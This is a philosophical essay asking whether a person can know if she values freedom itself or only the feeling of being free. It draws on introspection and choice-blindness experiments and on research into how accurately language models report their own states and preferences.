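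Alex Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), treats this as following a rule. For belief, the rule is that if something is true, you should believe that you believe it. For desire, it is roughly that if doing something is a desirable option, you should believe that you want to do it. So when Marta asks herself whether she wants to cross the border, she thinks about the crossing. She thinks of her sister on the far platform and of the fact that nobody can turn her back, and she may never think of the lightness.

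If Byrne is right, Marta can know that she wants to cross without noticing how the thought makes her feel. This removes one reason for suspecting that people want only signals. If she could discover her desires only by detecting inner signals, we might wonder whether she had discovered only a liking for those signals.

Byrne's rule doesn't settle which of the two she wants. Feelings can be desirable too, so if Marta considers the lightness, she will conclude by the same rule that she wants that as well. The rule also doesn't distinguish means from ends. A brother who finds it desirable to give his sister penicillin correctly reports that he wants to, even though giving it is only a means. To find out whether she wants freedom for its own sake, Marta would still have to imagine crossing without ever feeling light and ask whether it would be desirable.

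The rule also has exceptions. Someone with depression may judge that a walk would be desirable and have no wish to take one, and a smoker may want a cigarette that he thinks has nothing to recommend it. Byrne can say that the rule only has to work most of the time. Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), has a different explanation of how people know what they want. He thinks that a person ordinarily settles what she wants by considering what there is reason to want, so when Marta asks herself what she wants, her answer partly makes up her mind. Someone who can learn of a desire only from outside evidence, as a patient may accept her therapist's evidence that she wants revenge on her brother, is estranged from it.

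### The feeling that comes with the thought

There is a simple argument that imagining freedom can't tell Marta what she values:

1. To find out what she values, Marta imagines being free and notices how she reacts.
2. Imagining being free sets off some of the lightness that being free sets off.
3. So the thought of being free would attract her if she valued freedom, and it would attract her just as much if she valued only the lightness.
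4. So her reaction doesn't tell her which she values.

The second premise is plausible. Thinking about a lemon can make a person's mouth water, and Carruthers holds that people normally choose by the pleasure they feel when they imagine an option. If the other premises are also true, Marta learns nothing from imagining freedom in the ordinary way, however carefully she does it.

She can do better by imagining that she is free and never feels it. Suppose that a small injury has left her permanently unable to feel the lightness, though nothing else has changed. If she values only the lightness, an open border should no longer attract her. The table uses made-up probabilities to show how much she could learn from finding that it still does:

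| What Marta imagines | Chance that it attracts her if she values freedom | Chance that it attracts her if she values only the lightness | How strongly the attraction favours freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being free | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 to 1 |
| Being free and never feeling it, with no lightness while she imagines it | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 to 1 |
| Being free and never feeling it, with some lightness while she imagines it | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 to 1 |

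The last row is there because Marta herself may feel light while she imagines the scene. She can stipulate that the injured woman feels nothing, but Marta isn't injured, so the thought of an open border may still please her as usual. She could then mistake her own pleasure for a sign that the injured woman's life is attractive.

She should also compare the scene with a life in which she has the same injury but the border is closed. If she compares it with her present life, a life without any lightness may seem bleak even if she values freedom a great deal. The lightness is missing from both lives with the injury, so if she prefers the one with the open border, she isn't choosing it for the lightness she would have there. The commenter on *What are Emotions?* who imagined an operation to remove someone's happiness about a good outcome doesn't make this comparison. He adds a version in which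 the surgeon also gives the patient an urge to pursue the outcome, to preserve her motivation, and he expects people to refuse that too. But they may refuse because they are comparing the result with their present lives.

Marta can partly test whether she prefers the open border only because imagining it gives her pleasure. On some evenings she is probably so tired that she feels nothing when she thinks about the border. If she still prefers it open then, that pleasure can't be the reason. A hedonist could still attribute her preference to a faint distaste at the thought of the closed border, as he could with any choice.

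Her preference could also be left over from past experience. Someone who wants money only for what it buys may still feel drawn to an old banknote that shops no longer accept, because banknotes were useful to him for years. Marta may likewise have come to attach some value to freedom because it usually came with the feeling. But the man loses interest in the banknote once he reminds himself that it is worthless. If Marta fully takes in that the lightness will never come back, and still wants the border open a month later, her desire looks less like a leftover.

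She may also be attracted to the idea of being someone who loves freedom. In the comments on his essay, Wentworth discusses a similar case, a 12-year-old girl who has picked up a passion for crop tops and giant sweatpants from older girls she admires. He counts the style among her values if it attracts her in its own right, but not if she is feeling mostly a yearning to be liked. That distinction seems right, but to apply it the girl would have to know which of the two she is responding to. How well people can tell is partly an empirical question.

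### What people know about their choices

Marta could be wrong about what caused her choice, what she values for its own sake, or what she is feeling. Only a mistake about what she values for its own sake is directly relevant to whether she wants freedom, and most of the well-known experiments are about what causes people's choices.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The share of shoppers who chose each pair rose from left to right: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour as an outsider would, by applying a general theory about why people do such things rather than by observing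 their own minds.

The shoppers were wrong about what made them choose the stockings on the right, but probably not about wanting good stockings. Marta might not realise that she took a particular train because the timetable listed it last, and still be right that she wants to be free. Such results also give hedonists little support. If pleasure steered Marta's choices without her knowing it, it would be a hidden cause, as position was for the shoppers. That wouldn't show that she wanted pleasure, just as nobody thinks the shoppers secretly wanted to pick things on the right. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* mentions a related technique that stage magicians call "forcing". The magician makes a spectator take a particular option, and the spectator reports having chosen freely, so he is mistaken about both the cause of his choice and how free it was.

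More recent results are more favorable to introspection. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with a total of 1,144 participants. In two of them, participants made 100 choices in a row, each between two rental homes described by nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, they said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. Another study did the same with films.

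The average correlation between a person's reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.) Morris and colleagues described the housing task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of only 0.44. The researchers also paid other people to study a participant's choices and work out the weights. These observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the participants probably weren't just inferring their weights from their own behaviour.

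Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people's ratings of their own self-reflection and insight didn't predict it. Marta therefore shouldn't put much trust in a general sense that she knows herself well. The task was also easier than hers, because the researchers listed the relevant attributes and told people in advance to pay attention to how they chose.

These studies, too, are about the causes of choice. A participant could know exactly how much the kitchen had influenced her without knowing whether she wanted a good kitchen for its own sake or for the pleasure of cooking in it. But researchers could adapt the method to Marta's question by asking people to choose between countries that vary independently in how often the police turn travellers back and how free the residents feel. If a participant gave more weight to how often travellers were turned back than to how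 free residents felt, and said so, that would be some evidence that she knew what she valued. The researchers would also have to rule out that she only wanted to avoid the inconvenience of being turned back.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues published an experiment in which people looked at pairs of photos of women's faces and picked the face they found more attractive. An experimenter then handed them the photo they had picked and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the other photo. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87% of these switches at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice by citing features that only the face in the switched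 photo had.

In studies of "choice blindness", some participants explain why they picked a face that they didn't pick. They can't be reporting what caused their choice, so at least some sincere explanations are inventions. But this doesn't show that they were wrong about which face attracted them when they were looking at both, or that they wanted anything other than what they seemed to want.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick with moral opinions, which are closer to the things people value. Participants filled in a paper survey about general principles or about dilemmas then in the news. The researchers secretly altered the survey so that two of the answers expressed the opposite opinion, then invited participants to discuss their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many gave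 coherent arguments against the position they had taken a few minutes earlier.

If Marta ticked a box to say that governments shouldn't open people's letters, and soon afterwards fluently defended opening them, we would have some reason to doubt her equally fluent account of why she loves freedom. But she may have trusted the piece of paper more than her memory, which would be less worrying. Even on the worst interpretation, the study shows only that people can be confused about whether they object to something such as surveillance. It doesn't test whether those who do object care about the surveillance itself or about how it makes them feel.

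Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that people are often wrong even about what they are feeling now. *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) relies mostly on everyday examples. In one, his wife tells him he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He considers it honestly, finds no anger and says so, but he thinks she is usually right in such cases because she can read his face. People also tend to overestimate how large an area they see clearly. If you look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, you will probably have to move it surprisingly close to the centre before you can make out its suit.

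His argument is about felt states, so it applies to Marta's question only indirectly. It casts doubt on the imagination test, because she might mistake anxiety for yearning or fail to notice a faint pull. It casts equal doubt on anyone's claim to have found by introspection that he only ever wants feelings. If Marta can't tell whether she feels joy at the border or only relief, she is in a poor position to say that she wanted that feeling.

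### Systems that researchers can open up

Researchers can check a language model's reports about itself against what happens inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the internal activity that a word such as "dust" produced in a model, added this pattern while the model was doing something else, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and the standard models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In a test closer to motives, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply. The model called the word an accident, but if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" beforehand, it accepted the word as intentional. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspect that models which detect injections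 may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. The open-weight models they tested often reported an injected thought in these trials too, and couldn't reliably tell prompted concepts from injected ones even when they had a separate answer for each.

Other experiments have tested whether models can report their preferences. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two models to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with random preferences about a product such as condos. The models saw only examples of choices, but the weights they later reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they used. Training them to report accurately raised this to about 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the models were introspecting or had only learned to say the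 right thing. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model's reports can become accurate long after its choices do. Early in training, one model's reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later the correlation reached 0.83, although the model was never trained to report its preferences. In the models that reported accurately, the parts that mattered for choosing and for reporting also overlapped more. This is evidence that such reports can depend on what drives the choices. But the preferences were about things like the noise of a washing machine, and neither study tested whether the models valued a thing itself or only a signal of it.

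### Deciding that it is freedom

Suppose Marta tries all of this, gets mixed results, and concludes after much reflection that freedom is what she cares about. If she is reporting a desire she already had, she could be mistaken. But her conclusion might be more like a promise. Someone who says "I promise to come" makes a promise by saying it, and doesn't need evidence that she has made one.

Whether a decision can work like this depends on what valuing is. If valuing freedom means feeling a pull toward it, or having a reward system that responds to it, Marta can't start valuing it just by deciding to. Wentworth thinks people mostly can't choose what attracts them, though they can sometimes learn to like things. On Tenen's account, however, valuing something for its own sake depends on which reasons a person adopts and why she adopts them. Marta can decide to count "nobody could stop me" as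 a reason whether or not any lightness comes with it. If she really does so from then on, her decision has made it true that she values freedom for its own sake. The man who finds it annoying to shop for a sick friend may value helping in this sense, since he can treat his friend's illness as a reason to go without looking forward to the trip.

But she has to act on her decision. A man can decide on New Year's Eve that he values his health and then live exactly as he did before. If Marta has really committed herself to freedom, she should turn down a device that would only make her feel free, and she should still want to know about an old arrest warrant even when crossing the border no longer excites her. Other people can check whether she does these things. Her decision may create the value, but we would need to see how she behaves to know that it had.

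A hedonist might say that an agent commits herself to freedom because she enjoys thinking of herself as a lover of freedom. This may be true, but it would only explain why she made the commitment. A man may get married partly because he enjoys thinking of himself as a husband, but his commitment is still to his wife and not to that enjoyment.

People can also be wrong about what they endorse. A commenter on Wentworth's essay compares a heroin addict who hates his craving with a man who hates himself for sexual desires that his society condemns. Both men feel a strong desire, face disapproval, and say they want to be rid of the desire. The commenter believes the addict is right about this and the other man is wrong, but neither the desire nor the disapproval distinguishes them, and it isn't easy to say what does. The second man may have mistaken other people's disapproval for his own. Marta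 now lives among people who praise freedom, so she could likewise have adopted their opinion without noticing.

Endorsing something can change what a person wants, even when the endorsement rests on a mistake. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes that people in such experiments sometimes come to like a rejected option more within seconds of being tricked into thinking they chose it. If someone convinced Marta that she had always said she only wanted to *feel* free, she might start to want only that. A commitment she examines and keeps for years deserves more trust than a preference an experimenter has just planted.

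Her decision can do the most to settle the matter if there was no clear answer beforehand. Freedom and the feeling came together on nearly all of her trips, and the credit for her rewards may have gone partly to each. There may then be no fact about which she would have put first, just as the farmer may have had no view about distant aircraft until one flew over his land. If so, she isn't misreporting an earlier ranking when she decides that freedom comes first, because she had none. She could also have decided in favour of the feeling, but she couldn't learn from either decision what she wanted when she first crossed the border.
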